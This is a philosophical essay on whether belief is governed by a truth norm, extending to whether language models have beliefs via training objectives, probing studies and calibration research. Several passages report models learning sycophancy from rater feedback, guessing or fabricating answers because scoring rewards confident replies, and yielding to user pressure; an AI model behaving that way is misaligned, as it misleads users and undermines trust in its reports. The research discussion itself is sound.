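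*Believing for truth and the model of epistemic guidance* (2022) argues that the truth norm can guide someone without her having any thoughts about the norm. It guides her when she forms a belief in response to a good reason for that belief. She must be disposed to believe that p when the reason supports p, and to revise the belief when the reason no longer does. For example, someone believes that a cup is red because it looks red, and would stop believing this if she learned that the lighting in the room was abnormal. The paper contrasts her with Lena, a novelist who believes that her first novel is a great success and would believe it however badly the book had done. The norm has not guided Lena, even if the novel is a success.

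The paper argues, in part, that people form most of their beliefs too quickly and automatically to have inferred them from a norm. It cites six experiments, published by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in 1993, in which participants under an additional mental burden were much worse than the others at rejecting falsehoods but almost as good at arriving at true beliefs. This is what one would expect if people first believe what they take in and then reject some of it with more effort. The paper describes the evidence as inconclusive. If the paper is right, a juror who fully understands the truth norm may already believe the neighbour before asking herself whether she should.

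On this account of guidance, a chimpanzee that stops favouring a box when a stone explains the rattle looks very much like the person with the red cup. The truth norm would then guide the chimpanzee, and the second premise would be false. But being guided by the norm would then hardly differ from being regulated for truth. The juror, apparently unlike the chimpanzee, asks whether she should believe the neighbour and rejects her affection for him as irrelevant.

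If we reserve the word "guidance" for what the juror does, we can keep the second premise, but it becomes much harder to accept that a norm applies only where it guides. The juror also believes that the courtroom is warm and that the neighbour has a grey coat. No thought about the truth norm guided her in forming these beliefs, but they are still incorrect if false.

### Kornblith on reflection

One could reply that the juror, unlike a toddler, could examine her belief about the coat if anyone questioned it. Many philosophers have thought that this ability makes an important difference. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant about certain matters who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. BonJour denied that Norman's clairvoyant beliefs are knowledge, because Norman could not find a reason to trust them by reflecting.

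In a 2012 book, Hilary Kornblith argued against giving reflection this role. He argued, among other things, that it leads to a regress. Suppose a belief is justified only if its owner has considered it and believes she holds it for good reasons. This second belief can hardly help justify the first unless it is justified too, and for that she must have considered it and formed a third belief, about her reasons for the second. Adding more beliefs of the same kind will not supply what the first one lacked, because they will lack it too.

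Kornblith's other argument is that reflection is often unreliable. If the juror is asked why she believes the neighbour, she may sincerely mention his clear view of the door when in fact his pleasant manner persuaded her. Reflection will then have made her more confident but no more likely to be right. Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that even if Kornblith is right about the empirical facts, they concern people reflecting alone, and he has neglected reflection with others. This seems a fair point about juries, where another juror may notice that the neighbour is merely charming. It gives us a reason to value the concept of belief, which people use to discuss one another's mistakes, but it does not suggest that the truth norm applies to a belief only once somebody has discussed it.

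Christine Korsgaard connects reflection with reasons without requiring an infinite series of thoughts. On her view, an animal simply believes what it perceives, while a person can step back and ask whether what she perceives is a reason to believe anything. Once she has asked, she needs an answer, and the impulse to believe is no longer enough. The juror need not have questioned all her beliefs, as long as she can question any of them. But if some beliefs she has never questioned are justified, something other than reflection must justify them, which is much of what Kornblith wanted to show.

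Moran's account of reflection is a good answer to the regress. He treats the question of whether to believe something as a question about the thing believed, so the juror's reflection ends in a judgment about the defendant, which does not need support from a further belief about her own belief. However, the more reflection resembles ordinary thinking about the world, the less it distinguishes the juror from a three-year-old who looks under the bed a second time with the light on.

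Korsgaard and Moran may be right that people have a special responsibility for their beliefs because they can question them. A toddler would not have that responsibility, but her belief about the rabbit could still be incorrect.

### Whether the truth norm can guide anyone

So far the juror has been the clear case of someone who can follow the truth norm. Glüer and Wikforss argued in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that nobody can. To apply the norm "believe that p only if p is true" to the belief that the defendant was at home, the juror must first settle whether he was at home. But settling this is already forming a belief about it, so she can apply the norm only after she has formed the belief it was meant to guide.

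To apply the truth norm, a person must already have the belief that the norm was supposed to help her form. Other rules, such as "buy low and sell high", do not have this problem, because a trader can find out whether the price is low before she buys. Glüer and Wikforss add that the truth norm would only lead someone to believe what she had already concluded. They compare it to an oracle that always tells you to work out the answer yourself.

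Shah and Velleman had considered a similar objection in 2005. If deliberation aimed at believing the truth, it would apparently have to end with a piece of practical reasoning from two premises:

- I will believe that p if and only if p is true.
- p is true.

Accepting "p is true" amounts to making the judgment that the deliberation was supposed to produce. Shah and Velleman answer that the juror relies instead on methods she considers likely to lead to the truth. Once these lead her to judge that the defendant was at home, she normally comes to believe it without then needing to consult the norm. They conclude that deliberation cannot aim at truth directly.

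This is a plausible description of the juror, but it gives the truth norm a smaller role. She uses her methods to weigh the testimony, and the norm at most explains why she uses those methods. McHugh and Whiting note that Boghossian and Wedgwood also hold that the truth norm guides people indirectly, through norms about evidence. Swindlehurst points out that the regress of motivations threatens this proposal too. If the juror can follow the rule "believe what the evidence supports" only by first forming a belief about what it supports, another rule will have to guide that belief. Defenders of indirect guidance therefore also need to explain how someone can follow a rule without a further belief about it.

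Steglich-Petersen replied in 2010 that Glüer and Wikforss had confused a rule's condition with what someone must believe to follow the rule. To follow the trader's rule of buying when the price is low, one must believe that the price is low, but the rule's condition is the low price, not the belief. Likewise, the truth norm makes believing that p depend on whether p is true, even though nobody can apply the norm without forming a belief about p. In *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010), Glüer and Wikforss denied that they had confused these. They objected that the norm cannot influence a belief that has to exist before anyone can apply the norm.

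In *The No Guidance Argument*, Steglich-Petersen answers by comparing two people. One accepts a norm on which she ought to believe that p if and only if believing it would be pleasant. She asks whether it would be, decides that it wouldn't, and does not form the belief. The other accepts the truth norm, so she asks whether p, concludes that p, and believes it. The norm did not help her discover that p, and it added no belief to the one she had reached. But if she had accepted the pleasantness norm instead, she would not have formed that belief. Accepting the truth norm can therefore affect what people believe by changing which question they try to answer.

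Glüer and Wikforss later objected that this notion of guidance is too wide. They have a point, because many things affect which questions people ask. Curiosity about the weather also leads someone to ask whether it will rain, and nobody would call that following a norm. Still, Steglich-Petersen's example involves more than curiosity. The person takes truth, rather than pleasantness, to settle whether to believe something, and acts accordingly. This is as good a candidate as any for guidance by the truth norm.

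Steglich-Petersen's reply helps only people who have the concept of belief. Someone who wonders whether truth or pleasantness should determine what she believes must be thinking about beliefs. A toddler doesn't have that doubt, so there is nothing for the norm to resolve. But if Glüer and Wikforss are right, having the concept makes no difference. A juror who fully understands what belief is must still decide where the defendant was before she can apply the norm, just as she would have to decide this if she had never heard of it.

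If a norm applies only where it can guide, and the truth norm cannot guide anybody, then the truth norm applies to nobody, and the juror's false beliefs are no more incorrect than the toddler's. Glüer and Wikforss would welcome this result, since they deny that belief is subject to a truth norm. Conceptualists would not, so they have to show that the norm can guide the juror before they can argue that it doesn't apply to the toddler because it cannot guide her.

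Pereira (2025) explains in *O problema da ausência de orientação da norma da verdade em crenças* that Engel distinguishes a norm from the ways people express it and the ways it regulates their thinking. Engel also objects that Glüer and Wikforss assume a norm must motivate people by itself. Pereira defends both replies, but thinks Engel cannot answer the guidance problem merely by saying the norm is part of the concept of belief. If Engel's distinction is sound, a norm could apply to the juror's belief without having guided her to it. It could then apply to a toddler's belief in the same way, and the premise that norms apply only where they can guide would be false.

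### Blaming, criticising and assessing

Blame is the easiest response to rule out for believers who lack the concept of belief. If we blame a toddler for believing that her rabbit was under the cushion, we assume that she should have known better and could have seen that she should. She may have been careless, for example by throwing the cushion off the sofa without looking under it properly, but nobody can reasonably expect her to have asked whether her belief was well founded.

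McHugh and Whiting mention criticism as possible evidence that correctness is a real norm. People criticise someone who believes something despite clear evidence that it is false, which suggests that she has violated a norm. People sometimes intend the person they criticise to act on the criticism. Shah and Velleman give the example "You don't really believe that!", which they interpret as an unsubtle suggestion to stop regarding the thought as a belief. A toddler could not act on this suggestion, but her father can still correct her by saying "Look behind the sofa", and she can respond by thinking about the sofa. He can also criticise how she searches, as he might criticise how she holds a spoon, and help her to do it better.

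A believer needs only a belief to be open to assessment. Shah and Velleman say that people who regard a state as a belief will count it as a failure, as well as incorrect, if it is false, because the mechanisms that regulate it have failed. When such a state is true, the credit may belong to the subject's cognitive systems rather than to her for knowingly achieving it. We can say both things of a chimpanzee without assuming that it ought to have reflected.

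We can also assess how the chimpanzee formed its belief. Pereira reports a comparison that Engel takes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which an archer's arrow may hit the target even if the shot wasn't skilful. If a chimpanzee ignores a clear glimpse of food and picks the other box, and happens to be right because the experimenter has just switched them, its belief is true but badly formed. If it follows the glimpse and the food turns out to be a photograph, its belief is false but well formed. Both assessments hold whether or not the chimpanzee could make them itself.

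## Whether truth is the standard for a language model's internal states

Essentialists can ask of a language model, as they do of a chimpanzee, whether it has states that are incorrect simply because they are false. A model could have such states without having the concept of belief, but containing false information would not be enough. A misprint can put false information in a dictionary, but the mistake is the printer's. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) adds that someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow has no knowledge of wildlife.

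They assume for the sake of argument that some of a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states is a belief. A belief is supposed to be true, so they try to work out what a model's states are supposed to do by looking at how developers train it.

### What next-token training rewards

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which combine information from different tokens. It then gives every possible next token a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how pretraining improves these probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the start of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came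 next.

The size of the error is called the loss. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, in units called nats. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.61 when p is 0.01. Training reduces the average loss over a huge number of predictions.

Suppose that many training texts contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and that the next word is "Sydney" in 80 per cent of them and "Canberra" in the other 20 per cent. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

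L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

A model that predicts "Sydney" with a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.179 + 0.322, or about 0.50 nats. A model that gives "Sydney" 0.1 and the correct answer, "Canberra", 0.9 has an average loss of 1.842 + 0.021, or about 1.86 nats. The loss is lowest when the probability of "Sydney" is 0.8, and it grows without limit as the probability of "Canberra" approaches 1. Training on these sentences alone would therefore teach the model to repeat the mistake as often as people make it.

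Hofweber and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pretrained model is supposed to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text, and nothing else.
4. So its internal states are correct if they help it do this, whether or not they are true.
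5. So none of its internal states is a belief.

This argument applies even to a model that represents the world in great detail. A false picture of the world may be simpler than a true one and predict text just as well. For example, representing bulls as enraged by the colour red might help a model predict most stories about bullfights, though bulls actually react to the movement of the cape. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, nothing would be wrong with this representation, because it would help the model predict text.

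They make a similar point about consistency. People's beliefs ought not to contradict one another, because people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But a pretrained model learns from text that is full of them, so making the model consistent might even make it a worse model of that text.

### How truth could become the standard

Few people use a model that has only had this training. Hofweber and colleagues think truth could become the standard for a model's states in three ways. The one that applies to familiar chatbots is fine-tuning on human ratings. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to true answers. Being true may then become part of those states'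 function.

Hofweber and colleagues also worry that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that every rater approves only of answers they agree with. "Sydney" then earns approval 70 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 30 per cent, so fine-tuning favours the same mistake as pretraining. Raters also like answers for being helpful or elegant, and Herrmann and Levinstein remark that fine-tuning makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

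How much this matters depends on where functions come from. A beaver's alarm mechanism has its function only because of natural selection, but a model also has designers, and selection and design can conflict. Training favoured the answer "Sydney" because raters approved of it, but the developers collected the ratings to get true answers. When the two conflict, we usually judge a thing by what it was designed to do. If a factory tests its thermostats with a faulty thermometer and so sells only ones that keep rooms too cold, they are still supposed to keep rooms at the temperature on the dial. By the same reasoning, a model that says "Sydney" has failed, even if raters approved of that answer.

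However, the fact that the developers wanted true answers doesn't imply that any state inside the model is supposed to be true. A clock can show the right time without any of its cogs being right or wrong. Fine-tuning can give truth the role that Hofweber and colleagues describe only if some internal state represents that Canberra is the capital and the model gives the right answer because that state is true. Whether models have such states is partly an empirical question.

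Perception might also make truth the standard for a model's internal states. A model connected to a camera can have states that change with what the camera records, much as people's beliefs change with what they see. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that if perception has the function of being accurate, states that depend on it in the right way could be beliefs. They acknowledge that a camera might connect a model only to how things appear, but philosophers have the same worry about human vision.

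A more serious problem is that adding a camera doesn't change what training rewards. Suppose developers train a model to predict the captions of photographs, and most people who photograph dolphins call them fish. The model's loss will be lowest if it usually predicts "fish", however clear the photographs are. A chimpanzee uses what it sees to find food, and goes hungry if it is often wrong. A robot rewarded in training for picking up a cup would be more like the chimpanzee, because its success would depend on where the cup was, not on what anyone had said about it.

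Finally, developers could train a model on text they chose because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues stress that the choice has to be deliberate, because a function concerns what something is supposed to do, not what it happens to do. But two companies could train identical programs on the same encyclopedia, one because the encyclopedia is accurate and the other because it is free. The two models could end up with the same internal numbers and give the same answers, yet only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs. Anyone who thinks that functions depend on history must accept some cases like this, as the swampman case illustrates, but this one is especially hard to accept because the models differ only in why each company chose the encyclopedia. Training would also reward both models for repeating any error the encyclopedia contained.

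### Checked answers and rewarded guesses

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This ties the reward to truth more closely than ratings do. If most people believed that 17 × 24 was 398, the program would still reward only 408. But a program that checks only the final answer also rewards an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out, so it selects for true intermediate steps less reliably than for true conclusions. The method also doesn't work for questions whose answers a program can't check, such as whether ambition led Caesar to invade Gaul.

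Scoring can also favour guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that incentives like this help to explain why models make things up. According to a summary of their study published by Science Media Centre Spain, current evaluations reward confident and complete answers, so models learn to guess when they should say they don't know.

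A penalty for errors would change the incentive. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would be worth taking only when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.75.

Without a penalty, the model is like Owens's quiz contestant, whose guess aims at truth but is not a belief. So training that rewards right answers can make truth the standard for what a model prints without making the model print only what it believes. But to guess well, the model needs an internal state that ranks possible answers by how likely they are to be right, and that state is a better candidate for a belief than the guess is.

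### Truth as a means to prediction

The argument so far has been that pretraining leaves truth out and that something else has to bring it in. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubt the first claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They were replying to critics such as Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses what a system does with how it does it. An investor may care only about her profits and still have beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

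In the Australia example, suppose that tourists' blogs supply all the sentences that call Sydney the capital, and government documents supply all the sentences that call Canberra the capital. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart can predict "Sydney" in the blogs and "Canberra" in the documents, bringing its loss on these sentences close to zero. It might do this by representing that Canberra is the capital and that tourists often get this wrong. The same representation would help it predict texts about where parliament sits or where ambassadors live. But the model might instead represent what tourists write and what officials write separately, without treating either group as right.

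Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this and still deny that truth is the standard, because in their view even a true picture of the world is good only insofar as it helps the model learn the data. But something similar is true of animals. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, evolution maximises inclusive fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, and people track the truth as a by-product. If truth could not be the standard for a state that is useful only as a means to something else, essentialists who appeal to natural selection would have to deny that chimpanzees, and perhaps people, have beliefs.

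We can better distinguish the cases by asking what each state has to match in order to help. When a beaver hides from a wolf, its alarm helps because there is a wolf, whether or not other beavers think so. When a model predicts that a tourist will write "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, its prediction succeeds because tourists write that, even though the capital is Canberra. On an account like Millikan's, the beaver's state is therefore supposed to match the facts, and the model's is supposed to match what people write. A pretrained model could contain states of both kinds, so we can't tell which kind a given state is just from knowing that the model was trained to predict text.

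This makes Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion about pretrained models too strong, but it does not show that any pretrained model has beliefs. We already know that the investor has beliefs, so her case shows only that beliefs can serve other ends. Levinstein and Herrmann claim no more than this. They cite biological models of environments in which creatures gain nothing by learning how things are, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

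Goldstein and Levinstein defend a similar view of representation in a paper that first appeared as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). One of their conditions is that a state's capacity to carry information should come from some kind of selective process. They argue that research on the internal workings of language models suggests that the models meet this condition. They add that belief requires robust dispositions to act as well as representation.

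### A wider argument against belief in language models

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman divides views of belief into three types. Some deny that belief has any norm. "Mere constitutivist" views allow that there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativist views give the norm a stronger role. She argues that language models cannot have beliefs if either a constitutivist or a normativist view is correct, which is a more sweeping conclusion than Hofweber and colleagues reach.

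Her argument is based on the structure of language models, whereas Hofweber and colleagues base theirs on what developers train the models to do. Fine-tuning changes a model's numerical weights but usually not its basic design, so if the design is the obstacle, rewarding models for true answers will not remove it.

The step from a constitutivist view to her conclusion is harder than the step from a normativist one. A normativist might hold that believers must be able to follow the truth norm, or at least take some responsibility for following it. A language model would clearly fall short of that, but toddlers and chimpanzees probably would too. If the norm is a trivial part of what belief is, as on the constitutivist view, being subject to it demands very little, perhaps only a state with the right function, which a model fine-tuned for truthfulness might have. To exclude all language models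 without excluding toddlers, a constitutivist has to name something that a toddler's mind has and no language model could have. A body and a stake in being right are candidates, but neither is obviously part of what makes a state correct only if true.

Hernandez Flowerman's conclusion does not extend to views on which belief has no norm, and on many of those views it is fairly easy for an artificial system to have beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, which combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and added their suggestions to the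 plan.

Some philosophers define belief by how it disposes someone to act, given what she wants. Others hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner has beliefs on either view. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls for more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to them.

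An essentialist would reply that these theories leave out what makes a false belief a failure. If the agent's memory wrongly records that a neighbour has accepted the invitation, the agent will set out too many chairs. But a novelist's notes about a character could also fail to match her plot and spoil a chapter, without being false beliefs of hers. The essentialist therefore needs the agent's records to have the function of matching what happens in Smallville. There is a fairly good case that they do, since the designers included them so that the agents could act on what they had observed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces disputes about such systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The party planner illustrates this, since people could agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

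### Reading a model's states with probes

If some of a model's states represent what is true, researchers ought to be able to find them. One method is to train a probe, a small separate program that receives only the numbers inside the model at some point while it processes a sentence. If the probe can predict whether the sentence is true, those numbers contain information that correlates with truth.

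Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, to check that it had not just learned about one subject. The probes did fairly well, and Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with Meta's LLaMA 30b.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the same probes on negated statements. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that guessed at random would have been right about half the time. The probes for scientific facts had the following accuracy:

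| Statements and training | Last layer | Fourth-last layer | Eighth-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, after training on other subjects | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, after the same training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after further training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have worked on sentences containing "not". These probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they were partly responding to how a sentence would look without the word. A probe that ignored the negation would have classified roughly 18 per cent of the negated facts correctly, so these probes were not ignoring it altogether. Accuracy on negated statements about companies was also poor, between 43.1 and 55.5 per cent before the further training and between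 56.7 and 62.9 per cent after it.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties other than truth that a probe might detect, including being both true and free of negation, being commonly believed, and appearing in textbooks. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label true or false, and textbooks and most people tend to get those statements right. The same difficulty arises with human raters. It matters more here than in an ordinary engineering problem because a state that represents the content of textbooks is correct if it matches them, even when they are wrong.

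### Looking for consistency without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. They gave a model pairs of statements, each consisting of a statement and its negation, and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. If the probe outputs a for a statement and b for its negation, its loss for that pair is

(1 − a − b)² + min(a, b)².

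The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent for many combinations of model and data, but only 62.1 per cent for the one model they tested with the design that most chatbots use.

But a probe can achieve a perfect loss without responding to truth at all, by outputting 1 for every statement without a "not" and 0 for every statement with one. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b, the probe nearly did this. At the last layer, its output averaged 0.968 for the positive statements and 0.035 for the negated ones, though only about half of each were true. Across their attempts, accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent.

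They had followed Burns and colleagues in adjusting the numbers to hide which statements contained a negation, and they accept that a better adjustment might work. But they think consistency could not identify truth even then. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. A probe could therefore satisfy the formula while treating truths that are not commonly believed as false.

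Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's strength of belief from its answers instead. They ask the model whether p is the case and compare the total probability it gives to ways of saying yes with the total it gives to ways of saying no:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If a model is asked whether p is true and gives 0.4 to "yes" and similar answers, 0.1 to "no" and similar answers, and 0.5 to evasions, its credence in p is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. Researchers can then ask about the negation of p and check whether the two credences add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues note that this method fails for a model that can lie. Researchers who use it also assume that the model has beliefs. A pretrained model may give "yes" a high probability only because "yes" usually follows such questions in its training text.

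### Four conditions for a belief-like state

The failures of probes led Herrmann and Levinstein to ask what researchers should be looking for. They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it generally marks true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: the levels of confidence it gives to related statements fit together, as with a statement and its negation.
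- Uniformity: a single method of reading it works across many subjects, including those where researchers do not already know the answers.
- Use: the model uses it, along with other information, in working out what to print.

The use condition rules out some accurate probes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall, so she can forecast them accurately by reversing his predictions. Her forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but they are not his beliefs, because he uses his own predictions when he buys shares. A probe could similarly extract accurate answers from a model that does not use them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the preprint of Herrmann and Levinstein's article, suggests checking for use by testing whether a model generally does better at its tasks when it shifts from false beliefs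 to true ones.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested models against all four conditions. They used linear probes, which are too simple to do much computation themselves. They applied some to the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, and others to single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In large models, they found strong sensitivity to truth. Training the probes on varied data produced a way of reading truth that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate.

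To test whether the models used this information, they changed the models' internal numbers in the direction that a probe associates with truth or falsity, which is called steering. Steering reliably changed what the models did. This is a considerable advance on the earlier probes, which could show only that the information was present. Similarly, if the uncle's investments changed whenever someone altered a certain state in his brain, that would be good evidence that he used that state.

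Mendozza and Søgaard think their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by a fairly undemanding causal role. An essentialist needs more, because all four conditions describe what a state does, and a state can do something without being supposed to do it. The results are still relevant on a functional account, because if a model uses a mostly accurate representation to work out its answers, the accuracy probably helps explain why training produced the representation.

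A more telling test would use a question that most of the model's training text gets wrong. In the case of Australia, researchers could look for a state that marks Canberra as the capital even while the model continues a tourist's blog and predicts "Sydney". Altering that state should then change the model's predictions about where parliament sits but not its prediction of what the tourist will write. A state that represented only what people say about the capital would be unlikely to show this pattern.

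### Evidence and pressure

Wedgwood's version of essentialism puts less weight on a state's history. He holds that believers must have some rational dispositions, so it matters whether models change their answers for good reasons. This is hard to judge because a user's disagreement is evidence as well as pressure.

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 95 per cent, which is odds of 19 to 1 over Sydney. A user then says that the capital is Sydney, and people are three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds should fall to 19 to 3, or about 86 per cent, so the model should still answer "Canberra". If the user just repeats the claim more forcefully, the odds should hardly change, and switching to "Sydney" would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake to ignore an official announcement that the capital has moved.

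*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) examines how models respond when users express a belief about a factual matter in different ways. It covers 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Some expressions of belief swayed the models more consistently than others. Larger models tended to follow the user's stated belief less than smaller ones did, and instruction-tuned models followed it less than models with only pretraining.

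The two kinds of training differ roughly as one would expect from Hofweber and colleagues' argument. If a text begins with someone saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a sensible prediction of what comes later. A pretrained model that follows the user is therefore doing what it was trained to do, whereas a model that is supposed to answer truthfully has made a mistake. But following the user less doesn't show that a model responds to evidence, since a model that ignored users entirely would follow them least. Giving "I know" more weight than "I suspect" is also reasonable, though less so when the wording makes no difference to how likely the speaker is to be right.

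*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models stuck to what their choices implied. It used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so that it would not also be testing whether a model knew the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, although it also led to more failures of logic.

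A design closer to the chimpanzee experiments would give the model a reason and then discredit it. Researchers could show a model an atlas page that names Sydney as Australia's capital, then tell it either that the atlas is a spoof or that it has a blue cover. A model that responds to evidence should go back to "Canberra" more often when told about the spoof than when told about the cover. However, people who write about spoofs do not usually trust them either, so a model that only predicted what such people would write might do the same. Experiments on a model's answers therefore need to be paired with experiments on its internal states.

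Even a model that responded perfectly would not retain what it had learned. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model starts each new conversation in the same state. If Australia moved its capital to Perth, a user could tell the model so and get the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but the model would still tell the next user that the capital was Canberra. Only more training would change its lasting information about Australia. Helton's condition, that believers must be able to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence, therefore seems to fit the temporary states that a model forms during a conversation better than the information it retains between conversations. A language agent like the party planner in Smallville, however, can write down that the capital has moved and consult the record the next day.

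## Whether language models think about their own beliefs

If a language agent records that Australia's capital has moved to Perth and adds "Until today I believed it was Canberra", the first statement is about Australia, but the second seems to be about the agent itself. According to conceptualism, the truth norm guides only those who can think of their own states as beliefs, so it matters whether anything inside the model corresponds to the second statement.

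Language models learn from human writing to print sentences about their own beliefs, so a model could print one without representing its own internal states. People often assume this means that models have no such self-representation, but it doesn't show that, and researchers have found ways to test whether they do.

Whether language models think about their own beliefs may depend on which of four easily confused abilities we mean. A model might signal uncertainty by giving some answers more confidently than others. It might apply the word "belief" competently to other people, inferring that a tourist who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will look for parliament there. It might report its own states because it has some access to them, rather than by guessing what a system like itself would say. Finally, it might hold one of its own states to the standard of truth and revise that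 state as a result. The juror can do all four, but only the last is being guided by the truth norm.

### Signalling uncertainty

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. But a model can be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 60 per cent of a set of questions right would be perfectly calibrated on that set if it printed "60 per cent" after every answer.

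A better model might give half its answers 90 per cent confidence and the other half 30 per cent, and be right exactly that often in each half. Its overall accuracy is still 60 per cent, but it has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model that always prints 60 per cent scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The better model scores 0.09 on its confident answers and 0.21 on the rest, which averages 0.15.

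Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites earlier studies in which models had some ability to estimate their own knowledge, but adds that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. Lindsey also cites research that identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that help a model distinguish people and things it knows about from those it doesn't.

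Such a circuit could explain much of a model's calibration without any thought about beliefs. Models usually answer correctly when a name is familiar, so a model could base its confidence on familiarity. Hampton's monkeys may have used a similar cue when they declined memory tests. Some of a model's confidence may reflect only that obscure questions are hard for everyone. Researchers therefore have to compare a model with an outside observer to find out whether it has special information about itself.

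### Beliefs that other people hold

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. They collected 500 true statements from ten fields, made a false version of each, and built 13,000 questions from both sets. In one task, a user says she believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, because she has just said so.

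The fifteen models tested included members of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. On average, they answered 92.1 per cent of these questions correctly when the user's belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time when the false belief was someone else's. GPT-4o sometimes replied that it could not determine what the user believed, and sometimes corrected the user's mistake instead of answering. Newer models have superseded all fifteen, so these percentages don't describe current models.

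The "first person" in this test is the user, so the results don't show whether a model represents its own beliefs. They do bear on whether it has the concept of belief. The models did better with other people's false beliefs than with the user's, which suggests that they have some idea that a belief can be false. Their errors therefore seem to differ from the similar-looking error of a three-year-old who says that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is. Developers train models to correct users' mistakes, and this may have kept the models from answering a question they could otherwise have answered. The question is also odd, and a person might reply "Well, it isn't true" if a friend asked it.

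The models had more trouble with knowledge. They did not consistently treat knowledge as requiring truth, and their accuracy fell in some tasks about whether one person knows that another knows something. Understanding belief includes seeing how it differs from knowledge, so these failures are better evidence of a gap in their grasp of the concept of belief.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no success on such tests would show that a language model has the concept of belief. His argument is roughly this:

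1. A system that learns only from statistical associations, and starts without any assumptions about causes, cannot learn what causes what.
2. Language models are systems of this kind.
3. Having the concept of belief requires understanding a causal theory, which includes such claims as that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
4. So language models do not have the concept of belief.

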